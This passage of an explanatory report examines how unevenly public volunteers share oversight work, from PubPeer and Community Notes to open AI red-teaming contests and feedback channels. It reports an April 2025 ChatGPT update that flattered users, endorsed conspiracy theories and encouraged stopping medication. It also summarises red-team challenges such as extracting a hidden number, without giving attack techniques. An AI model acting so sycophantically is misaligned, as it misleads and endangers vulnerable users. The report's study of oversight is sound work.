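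*Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (Maddi, Monneau and colleagues, 2023) excludes 47,633 publications whose only comment came from the automated account. The remaining 51,882 are still more than eight times as many as on PubMed Commons, though over a longer period. They make up 0.03% of the 156.7 million publications in OpenAlex, its comparison catalogue. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (Lou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses different data and puts the share of papers with comments at 0.27% across all fields.

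Free access to papers does not seem to attract commenters. Maddi and colleagues found that, within the same discipline, papers anyone can read without a subscription were 16% less common on PubPeer than in the literature as a whole, the opposite of what they had expected.

PubPeer attributes its success to anonymity. Scientists depend on one another for recommendations, collaborations and promotion, so signed criticism can be risky. Science Integrity Digest's *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019) notes that anonymous posting quickly became the popular choice on the site. On PubMed Commons, where everyone had to sign, the longest discussion was about anonymity, with 33 comments by six people.

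For *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, Wager and Veitch read every comment on PubPeer up to the end of 2016 about research articles in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. People had posted 71 comments on PubPeer itself, 67 (94%) of them anonymously. Another 106 comments had come from PubMed Commons, which required commenters to sign their names. PubMed Commons had therefore attracted more comments on these journals despite requiring names, so anonymity alone can't explain PubPeer's lead.

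PubPeer's focus on misconduct explains more of it. *Classification and analysis of PubPeer comments* (Ortega, 2022) examined 39,985 posts and found that more than two-thirds reported some kind of misconduct, mainly manipulated images. In the three clinical journals, where PubPeer had no lead, only 4% of comments concerned fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Research on non-coding RNA, by contrast, is a branch of genetics with many fraudulent papers. Lou and colleagues report that 5.92% of papers in this field had PubPeer comments, about 22 times the average for all fields. They read the comments on 100 of these papers that had not been retracted and found concerns about images, data, ethical approval or consent in 95 cases.

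According to Yandell's *Concerns Raised Online Linger*, PubPeer's founders wanted a place for general discussion and were surprised by how many posts pointed out significant problems. Anonymity and reports of misconduct probably reinforce each other, since few people want to sign an accusation of fraud.

PubPeer users have found many serious problems despite commenting on so few papers. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (deevybee, 2026) covers 800 articles with at least 100 citations that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Deevybee, a blogger, expected 10% to 20% of them to have earlier PubPeer comments, but 58% did. Ten prolific commenters accounted for 27% of the 800. This is good evidence that a small group of outsiders can spot bad papers before journals act, though it doesn't prove that the comments caused the retractions.

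Studies that start from retracted papers miss the flaws that nobody noticed. Lou and colleagues ran image-checking software on 325 very similar papers, mostly about a bone cancer, that had not been retracted or received a PubPeer comment. The software flagged 124 of them (38%) for suspected duplicate images. A flag is not proof, but many bad papers may have escaped notice even in a field where PubPeer users were unusually active. Comments can also fail to reach anyone who could act on them. Editors at the three clinical journals didn't know about the PubPeer comments on their own articles, although they had learned of some of the problems from other sources.

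### Public comments at AI conferences

Machine learning researchers often submit their papers to conferences that use OpenReview, a website where outsiders can comment on some submissions alongside the assigned reviewers. Rao, Payan and colleagues (*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in such conferences, mostly as both authors and reviewers. The survey asked how they felt about commenting publicly on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Of those who answered, 32% were not comfortable commenting, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 24% were comfortable using their own names. If people acted on these answers, a rule requiring names would reduce the number of possible commenters by almost two-thirds.

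People who feel comfortable commenting may still not do it, however, and a few respondents said they rarely saw public comments. About 30% of authors agreed that outside comments had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013, after the first year of the ICLR conference. ICLR was much smaller then, so attendees may have paid more attention to each paper.

The number of submissions with comments does not necessarily show how many people take part. In November 2025, ICLR found that one malicious user had posted comments on 600 papers, identifying their anonymous reviewers after a data leak. The organisers froze public commenting and deleted the posts. That user alone would have added 600 papers to a count of outside participation, and the automated account on PubPeer would have added tens of thousands.

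### Many eyes on open-source code

Anyone may read the code of open-source software. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that with enough users and developers, somebody will soon run into almost any problem, and somebody else will see how to fix it. This is plausible for a bug that makes a program crash, because users will notice it without trying. But a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so somebody has to look for it.

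Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One feature let a computer test a connection by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one, so an attacker could send a very short message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

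A contributor submitted the faulty code in 2011, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it missed the error. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012. Two years later, a security engineer at Google and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the flaw. Anyone could have read the code in the meantime, but few people had much reason to. Steve Marquess, who handled fundraising for OpenSSL, wrote afterwards that the project had only one full-time developer and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Each company that used OpenSSL could easily assume that another had checked it, much as in the volunteer's dilemma.

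The xz backdoor, discovered in 2024, was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. Reading the public code would not have revealed all of it, because some of the malicious code was disguised as test data and a script needed to activate it was only in the packaged release.

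Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted it. He found it while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing XZ Utils. Being able to inspect the software helped him find it, which supports Raymond's claim. But a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay, and this attacker had been the most active volunteer when Collin needed help.

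## How unevenly is the work shared?

XZ Utils depended on one volunteer for years, and ten PubPeer commenters accounted for more than a quarter of the retracted papers in deevybee's sample. Both are examples of participation inequality, where a small share of contributors does a large share of the work. Researchers have found it in nearly every open project they have measured, but its degree varies a good deal, and it matters more for some jobs than for others.

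### The 90-9-1 rule

The best-known description of participation inequality is the 90-9-1 rule, which the web usability specialist Jakob Nielsen set out in an October 2006 article. *Participation Inequality* (Churbuck, 2006) quotes him as saying that in most online communities, 90% of users are lurkers who read but never contribute, 9% contribute a little, and 1% "account for almost all the action". Nielsen credits Will Hill, a colleague at Bell Communications Research, with the first thorough study of the pattern in the early 1990s. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2024) later gave each group's share of the work, with the top 1% making about 90% of contributions and the next 9% making about 10%.

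Four health forums, for people dealing with problem drinking, depression, panic or smoking, fit the rule fairly well. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) counted 578,349 posts by 63,990 registered members. The top 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and everyone else wrote 1.7%. But 89% of the posts came from the smoking forum. On the other three forums, the top 1% wrote between 59% and 63%, well short of Nielsen's 90%. About 19% of members had posted at least once. The share of all readers who posted was lower, because anyone could read the forums without registering.

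The figure of 90% lurkers is far too high for some communities. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports that 60% to 70% of registered users never posted in two British communities for people with respiratory conditions. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 people in which 59.7% had started or joined a discussion, though ten members wrote 42% of the posts that opened discussions. People who share a rare problem may be much more willing to speak up than the general public. That is encouraging for schemes that collect reports from people harmed by an AI system, although a few of those people will probably still do much of the work.

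### How to compute a Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient summarizes inequality in one number, from 0 when everyone contributes equally to nearly 1 when one person does everything. For $n$ people, where person $i$ contributes $x_i$ items and the average is $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} |x_i - x_j|}{n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

The top of the fraction adds up the differences between every two people, counting each pair once. Suppose ten reviewers check 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 80 answers from a chatbot. That makes 100 answers, or 10 each on average. Each of the six people who checked one answer is 79 behind the busiest reviewer, so those six pairs contribute 474. The other 39 pairs contribute 304, for a total of 778, so

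$$G = \frac{778}{10^2 \times 10} = \frac{778}{1{,}000} \approx 0.78$$

If one reviewer had checked all 100 answers, the result would have been 0.9, the highest possible for ten people.

The Gini coefficient also depends on who is counted. If the organiser had invited 100 people and the other 90 had done nothing, the coefficient would be 0.98 for the same work. Researchers usually have data only on people who contributed at least once, so most published figures leave out everyone else. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, acknowledges that its measures of inequality are probably too low for this reason.

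### Writers and raters on Community Notes

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.8 million notes written up to July 2025. The Gini coefficient for writers was 0.68. The top 10% of writers wrote 58% of the notes, and the top 1% wrote 28%.

Writing has become more evenly shared. The coefficient for each month was above 0.6 in the early years and about 0.5 from late 2023. (Monthly figures tend to be lower than the overall one, because someone who writes steadily for years builds up a lead that no single month shows.) Notes also began to conflict more often as more people wrote them. When there were few writers, notes on the same post mostly agreed that it was misleading. After Community Notes expanded worldwide in early 2023, the share with conflicting notes rose to 69% among posts with more than one note. The posts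 themselves may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that the new writers caused the disagreement.

Raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of notes, including those they agreed were unhelpful. Posts that got a helpful note received it an average of 65.7 hours after they appeared. The median was 15.3 hours, so some very late notes pull the average up. It is hard to attribute either result to the concentration of writing, since disagreement grew while writing was becoming less concentrated.

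On Community Notes, rating is more concentrated than writing. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people up to December 2025 and found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, with a Gini coefficient of 0.78. The coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed at about 0.8 since. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) also found that inequality in Reddit communities increases with size and then levels off. A bigger crowd therefore may not share the work more evenly.

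Each person can rate a note only once, so a group that gives 80% of all ratings does not necessarily have 80% of the say on a particular note. The most active raters matter because they rate so many notes.

They also appear to be more partisan. For about 10% of the ratings, Nudo and colleagues knew whether the post's author was on the Democratic or the Republican side. They counted a "helpful" rating as opposing the author's party if the note called the post misleading, and as supporting that party if the note defended the post. A "not helpful" rating counted the other way. Each person with at least 30 ratings got a score from −1 (always favouring Democrats) to 1 (always favouring Republicans).

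The scores fell into two groups, and the researchers measured how far apart the groups were relative to the spread within each. A value above 2 indicates that the groups are distinct. The value was 2.80 among the least active tenth of raters and 4.17 among the most active tenth, who also leaned Republican.

This is reasonable evidence of polarisation, but the scores don't account for whether the notes were accurate. Someone who approved only accurate notes, all of them on false posts by Republicans, would score −1. Scores based on 30 ratings are also much noisier than scores based on thousands. This noise makes the two camps overlap more, so it may explain some of the difference between casual and heavy raters.

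### Taking out the busiest raters

Because the Community Notes code is public, Nudo and colleagues could test how much the results depend on the most active raters. They ran the algorithm on all the ratings, then ran it again without those from the ten most active raters, and repeated this for the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. They also lifted the rule that locks a note's status after two weeks, so that any note could change.

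Without the ten busiest raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes (3%) disappeared, and 7,768 others lost their Not Helpful status. Removing 10,000 people, still less than 1% of raters, had a much larger effect. Of the notes that were rated Not Helpful either with or without those people, 69% had that status in both cases.

A small number of people can make a difference because many notes have few ratings to spare. By Laprevotte's formula, if a note loses one of its ten ratings, the average it needs rises from about 0.76 to 0.80. If the lost rating was favourable, the note's own average falls.

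Nudo and colleagues call the system "structurally unstable" and conclude that a note's visibility often depends on a few dozen people. "Structurally unstable" seems too strong for the smallest test. Removing ten people out of 1.3 million made 3% of displayed notes disappear, which is a striking effect for so few people, but Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared in normal operation. The simulations also assume that nobody would have stepped in for the missing raters. And because the researchers removed only the busiest people, the results can't separate the effect of losing those particular people from the effect of having fewer ratings.

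### Citizen science, Wikipedia and OpenAssistant

In citizen science, volunteers help researchers collect or analyze data. Zooniverse, a large citizen science platform, gives them small tasks such as classifying a picture of a galaxy or transcribing a page from an old ship's log. These tasks are more like checking AI output than posting on a forum is, because an organiser needs someone to look at each item in a set.

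*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni) tracked seven Zooniverse projects for their first 180 days. The projects attracted 100,386 participants, who gave 129,540 hours of unpaid work. On average, 73% of a project's participants never came back after their first day, and they did only 15% of the work. The most important contributors were those who returned on several days, even if they did only a little each time.

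The table compares these projects with others. The figures for open-source software and Wikipedia also come from Sauermann and Franzoni, who took them from earlier studies. *Quantifying online citizen science* (Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues, 2023) provides the rows for Galaxy Zoo, SETI@home and iNaturalist, based on 30 days of activity in November 2019.

| Project | Work counted | Share done by the top 10% | Gini coefficient |
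|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes, writers | Notes | 58% | 0.68 |
| Open-source software | Contributions to development | not given | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| iNaturalist | Sightings of plants and animals | 69% | 0.76 |
| Community Notes, raters | Ratings | not given (top 20%: about 80%) | 0.78 |
| SETI@home | Computing power | 71% | 0.82 |
| Galaxy Zoo | Classified images | 79% | 0.84 |
| Seven Zooniverse projects | Classified items | 79% on average | 0.85 on average |
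| Wikipedia | Contributions | not given | 0.92 or more |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the studies cover different periods and kinds of work. On SETI@home, volunteers' computers did the calculations, so someone could become a top contributor by owning a lot of machines. Projects on a single platform also vary widely. *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers* cites a study in which Gini coefficients for Zooniverse projects ranged from 0.54 to 0.94. Work on Community Notes is among the most evenly shared in the table, so it is hard to argue that its writers are an unusually narrow elite for a volunteer project.

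OpenAssistant was a volunteer effort to create free training data for chatbots. Volunteers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and rated one another's messages for qualities such as helpfulness and rudeness. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks. That is about 46 tasks each on average, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data, which the researchers warn could bias it.

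The volunteers also preferred some tasks to others. Writing an opening prompt was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. In the released data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations had only an opening prompt. Writing the assistant's reply took more effort and often some research, so the organisers gave extra points for it. An AI oversight scheme could easily have the same problem, with more people suggesting things to check than checking them.

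How people heard about OpenAssistant also shaped the data. The dataset contains a lot of Spanish, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community. The 270 contributors who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male. Models trained on these volunteers' ratings learn what this group considered helpful or rude.

### Finding flaws and judging what is acceptable

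Heavy contributors can be better at the work. In six of the seven Zooniverse projects, the top 10% of contributors were faster than the rest, and on average they took 14% less time per item. They were generally no faster on their first day, so Sauermann and Franzoni attribute the difference to practice. This doesn't show that heavy contributors were more accurate, but unequal participation doesn't seem to rule out accurate results. BashTheBug volunteers judged from photographs of laboratory plates how much of each drug it took to stop tuberculosis bacteria from growing. Participation was more unequal than in the average Zooniverse project, but the crowd still produced accurate measurements.

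Depending on a few people is a weakness, however. If the busiest of the ten reviewers in the earlier example gets bored and leaves, as volunteers often do, 80% of the checking stops. Someone with a commercial or political aim could also gain a lot of influence just by being more active than everyone else.

How much an uneven split matters depends on the job. It does little harm when the job is finding flaws, because other people can verify a finding no matter who made it. If one doctor finds 80 of the 100 known errors in an AI scribe's notes, others can check each one against what the patient said.

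The main risk is that a few people will keep looking in the same places. Nudo and colleagues found that raters on Community Notes kept returning to posts by the same authors. As raters gave more ratings, the number of different authors they covered levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. Similarly, a cardiologist might report dozens of errors with heart drugs and never see a note from the children's ward. An organiser can reduce this problem by tracking what nobody has looked at.

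The 80 reports would also be a poor guide to how common errors are across the hospital, since they may reflect one doctor's diligence more than a widespread fault.

Concentrating the work in a few people does the most harm when they are judging what is acceptable, such as whether a chatbot's joke about religion is offensive. The verdict depends on who is judging, so nobody can check it against a recording. Suppose the busiest of the ten reviewers does 80 of the 100 reviews and finds 75% of answers acceptable, while the other nine accept only 25% of similar answers. The approval rate is 65% if every review counts equally, but 30% if every person does. An organiser who reported 65% as the crowd's opinion would mostly be reporting the opinion of the busiest reviewer.

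Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each rater can do or giving less weight to the most active. Either would help, but both have drawbacks. In the example, a limit of eight answers per person would leave only 28 of the 100 reviews, and the busiest reviewer would still account for eight of them. Giving all ten people equal weight would keep every review, but six of them gave only one answer each.

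Neither method brings in people who never took part. Strasser and colleagues estimate that 92% of SETI@home's participants and 68% of Galaxy Zoo's were men, so dividing the work equally among them would still not have represented the public. That clearly matters when volunteers decide which jokes a chatbot may tell, though it may not matter much when they classify galaxies.

On Community Notes, rating is more concentrated than writing. Concentration among writers is fairly safe because raters can reject a bad note, but concentration among raters is riskier because they do the judging. The bridging algorithm gives some protection, since heavy raters from one camp cannot publish a note by themselves, and a note that committed partisans on both sides approve probably does have broad appeal. But the algorithm has much less information about the views of people who seldom rate, and they are most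 of the contributors.

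## What happened when the public was invited to check AI systems?

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, issued one of the first large open calls for help in checking an AI system. In 2020 it released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube recommendations they wished they hadn't watched. By Mozilla's count, 37,380 people made the effort to install it, but only 1,662 of them (4.4%) had sent any reports by May 2021. They sent 3,362 reports, about two each.

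Volunteers who never reported a video still helped, because Mozilla's extension recorded how much they used YouTube. Mozilla needed that data as well as the reports to estimate how often people came across a video they regretted. YouTube's recommendations had led people to 71% of the reported videos. By the time Mozilla published its results, YouTube had taken down almost 200 of the videos it had recommended to volunteers, though it may have done so for reasons unrelated to the reports.

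In 2021, Twitter launched an "algorithmic bias bounty", a contest to find bias in the algorithm that decided which part of a photo to show in the feed (Park, Barreto and colleagues, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). The winning entrant altered pictures of faces and found that the algorithm tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. One capable person was enough to establish this, so turnout hardly mattered. The finding changed little on the site because Twitter had already begun to show whole photos.

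### DEF CON and the contests that followed

In August 2023, about 2,500 people queued for a public test of eight chatbots before it opened at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. Trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses is called red teaming.

The organisers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants over two and a half days. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the chatbots and submitted 6,384 claimed successes for grading. The graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, an average of 1.2 per participant. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which does not match their totals.

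SeedAI, a nonprofit that helped run the event, flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants, so the open call did not produce the whole crowd. The organisers chose DEF CON partly for its "built-in access to the hacker community", according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The turnout is impressive, but the open call drew on people who had already travelled to a hacking conference.

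The work was unusually evenly shared, at least at the top. The three prizewinners had 58 accepted submissions between them, only 2% of the total. On Galaxy Zoo and similar projects, a few people come to contribute far more than everyone else over months or years, and a weekend leaves little time for that.

The results were useful in a general way. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports the main finding, that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into factual errors. It is less clear what changed as a result. In the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), officials predicted that the data would help researchers learn which of the companies' safeguards worked. The organisers published a report the next year, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural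 Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) includes its executive summary. The organisers' slides show how many submissions were accepted but not how many flaws were fixed.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that entrants at the 2024 event had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document in which developers describe what a model is meant to do and where it falls short. This required evidence of a pattern, whereas a single bad answer would have scored points the year before. The organisers counted 495 participants, less than a quarter of the 2023 figure. The harder task may have put people off, but the first event also had White House backing and a great deal of press coverage.

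That autumn, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, opened an online exercise to every adult living in the United States. It ran the exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make mistakes, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report that 457 people enrolled but don't say how many submitted anything. The organisers chose the team for a second, in-person round from the 30 highest scorers.

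Contests have continued, mostly as "capture the flag" games, in which players score points for solving set tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day game run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute (Gray Swan, 2025), and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the number of participants. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead had partner institutes in 14 countries nominate the testers, who came to Singapore for a three-hour game (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026).

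| Event | Who signed up or could take part | Who took part | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | About 2,500 in the opening queue | 2,244 | 2,702 accepted submissions |
| Humane Intelligence and NIST, autumn 2024 | 457 enrolled | Not given | 30 top scorers eligible for a second round |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | Open to the public | Nearly 2,000 | 62,000 successful attacks |
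| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 504 registered | 217 (43%) | About 74 solved the last task |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 nominated testers | All of them | Everyone solved a task in English and one in a regional language |

More than half of the people who registered for the HackerOne game never tried a task, so enrolment figures such as Humane Intelligence's 457 probably overstate how many people did any checking. Nobody dropped out that way in Singapore, where each tester was nominated, flown in and given a place at an in-person event.

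Gray Swan's contest drew about as many people as DEF CON, but they did far more work. Competing for a share of $171,800 in prizes, they made 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 900 each, and about 3.4% succeeded. Governments seem to find such contests worthwhile. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was a partner in one, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

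Ordinary participants also fail most of the time. Park and colleagues asked 71 people to attack a shopping assistant, and on average they succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. With AI tools that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports, they succeeded in 14.2%. But participants often accepted the tools' judgments and drafts with little change, which weakens the case for involving people at all.

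Some people who turn up to check an AI system will miss its problems. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from 32 applicants, paid each of them £40 and asked them to examine a search engine. One set of results contained deliberate manipulation. Participants had already come to trust the better of the two ranking systems, and they missed manipulations.

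The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a bounty on accessibility from 6 October to 7 November 2025, according to its *Insights*. It planned for this to be the last bounty it hosted itself, and said it was working to move the programme to Zindi, a platform where data scientists already compete. Humane Intelligence also offers red teaming as a paid service.

### Channels that stay open

People use AI systems every day, so several organisations collect feedback continuously rather than only during contests. The most informative figures come from *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied comments that physicians in a large US hospital system typed into an AI medical scribe app made by Abridge. Over 16 months, 470 physicians used the app in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%).

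Only 55 physicians (12%) left any comment, and one of them left 151, almost a third of the total. The 67 comments about sleep medicine seem to come largely from a single specialist, so Dai and colleagues point out that they don't show the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. They add that many physicians who left no comment may have had concerns but corrected the note and moved on.

The comments were still useful. After the researchers removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety, 390 remained. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong drug names and doses. Others described conditions that the scribe had invented. The hospital system also surveyed everyone who used any AI scribe, and 279 physicians replied. Only 50 of them used Abridge, so the survey drew responses from about as many Abridge users as the comment box had.

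Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take much less effort, just a single click under a chatbot's answer. OpenAI uses the clicks to train ChatGPT and to compare new versions with old ones. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but doesn't say how many answers get a click. The 0.93% for scribes is a poor substitute, because typing a comment takes more effort and physicians have a professional duty to get the note right. A click also doesn't record the reason, so a thumbs-down could mean that an answer is false or that it is true but unwelcome.

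The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions about harm from any AI system. When Dai and colleagues described it in their paper on aggregated reporting, its newest entry was number 1,075, about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. Entries are typically news events, so the database is a useful record of what journalists have found, but a dangerous answer that a chatbot gives someone at home is unlikely to appear in it.

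The busiest channel for public checks of AI systems is probably LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. In return, visitors can use leading models for free. By January 2024, about nine months after launch, the site's developers had counted about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

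Many people doing a little can evidently add up to a lot. AI companies watch the site's rankings closely, so they also have a reason to try to manipulate them. But voters choose the answer they prefer, and most will not check whether it is true. Dai and colleagues note that the site's main purpose is to rank models, so it isn't designed to explain what is wrong with any one of them.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

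While preparing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users got by default, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that shaped the model's training. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, meaning the model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say.

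OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of them recalled that users liked the answers of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it chose HH based on the user data.

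OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other people posted answers that encouraged them to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

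Besides receiving complaints, OpenAI was monitoring usage and internal signals that weekend, and its own testers had raised doubts before the launch. But those doubts had not stopped the release, and the formal tests had looked good, so the public reaction was very likely decisive. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", but neither of its two accounts gives the number of people who did, out of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week.

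According to Dai and colleagues, an unorganised crowd could easily catch this fault because it affected nearly everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and anybody could produce an example in a minute. The examples were also funny or alarming enough to spread. A fault that gives wrong advice to a small group of patients has none of these features.

Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying". His criticism covered "the last couple of" updates, including the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

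An earlier warning about that kind of behaviour had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down or post a complaint.

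The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In August, it replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. From a sample of conversations after that release, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This suggests that many more people were at risk than complaints or news stories had revealed, though it doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

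### Three years of posts on Reddit

Some people had long been describing this kind of attachment in public. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% by the end of the period. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

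The researchers then asked how soon somebody could have noticed. They designed a monitoring system that sorts posts into topics and watches for growth in any topic that a person has marked as important. For each one, it tests the assumption that

$$p_t \leq 1.05 \times p_{\text{past}}$$

where $p_t$ is the share of posts on day $t$ that touch on the topic and $p_{\text{past}}$ is the average share before monitoring began. This is a sequential test, like the one proposed for loan decisions, and it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 10% or less, however long it runs. Run on the old posts, the system raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update.

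This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and picked the therapy topic by hand. A version that used topics learned only from the earliest posts never raised an alert. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and probably nobody would have found that worrying. More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm, since a fifth of the posts about therapy alone were stories of how ChatGPT had helped.

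By then OpenAI knew something about the risk of emotional reliance, which it had discussed in a document published in August 2024 and studied that autumn with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dai and colleagues say the information was there "if anyone had been paying attention", but make no claim about what the company should have done. In this case the public did turn up, but nobody added up their posts.

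This crowd also differed from those on health forums or Community Notes. The posts came from 89,346 people, with a median of one post each, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. The count leaves out replies, very short posts and posts that drew fewer than two comments, so it may miss some heavy users. Still, most people seem to have posted when they had something to say and then stopped, which suits a reporting scheme well.

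Even counted over three years, though, the posters would amount to fewer than two in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. Reddit users also tend to be younger and more educated than the wider population, and are more often white and male.

### What sets the busy channels apart

LMArena asks visitors to vote right after they read two answers to their own question. Voting takes a second and is part of what they came to do. A doctor who comments on an AI scribe's error mostly helps other doctors' patients. This difference in personal benefit probably explains much of the gap between 90,000 voters and 55 commenting physicians, although LMArena can also draw voters from the whole internet.

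People at DEF CON could choose among the 21 challenges, and their choices suggest that fun matters too. They held 2,350 conversations to extract the hidden credit card number, compared with 275 to get a chatbot to give false information on citizens' rights and 191 to test whether it treated minority groups differently out of excessive caution. Finding a secret number is a game with a clear win, while the other two challenges take knowledge and careful comparison. An organiser who lets volunteers choose can therefore expect a lot of help with puzzles and much less with testing for discrimination.

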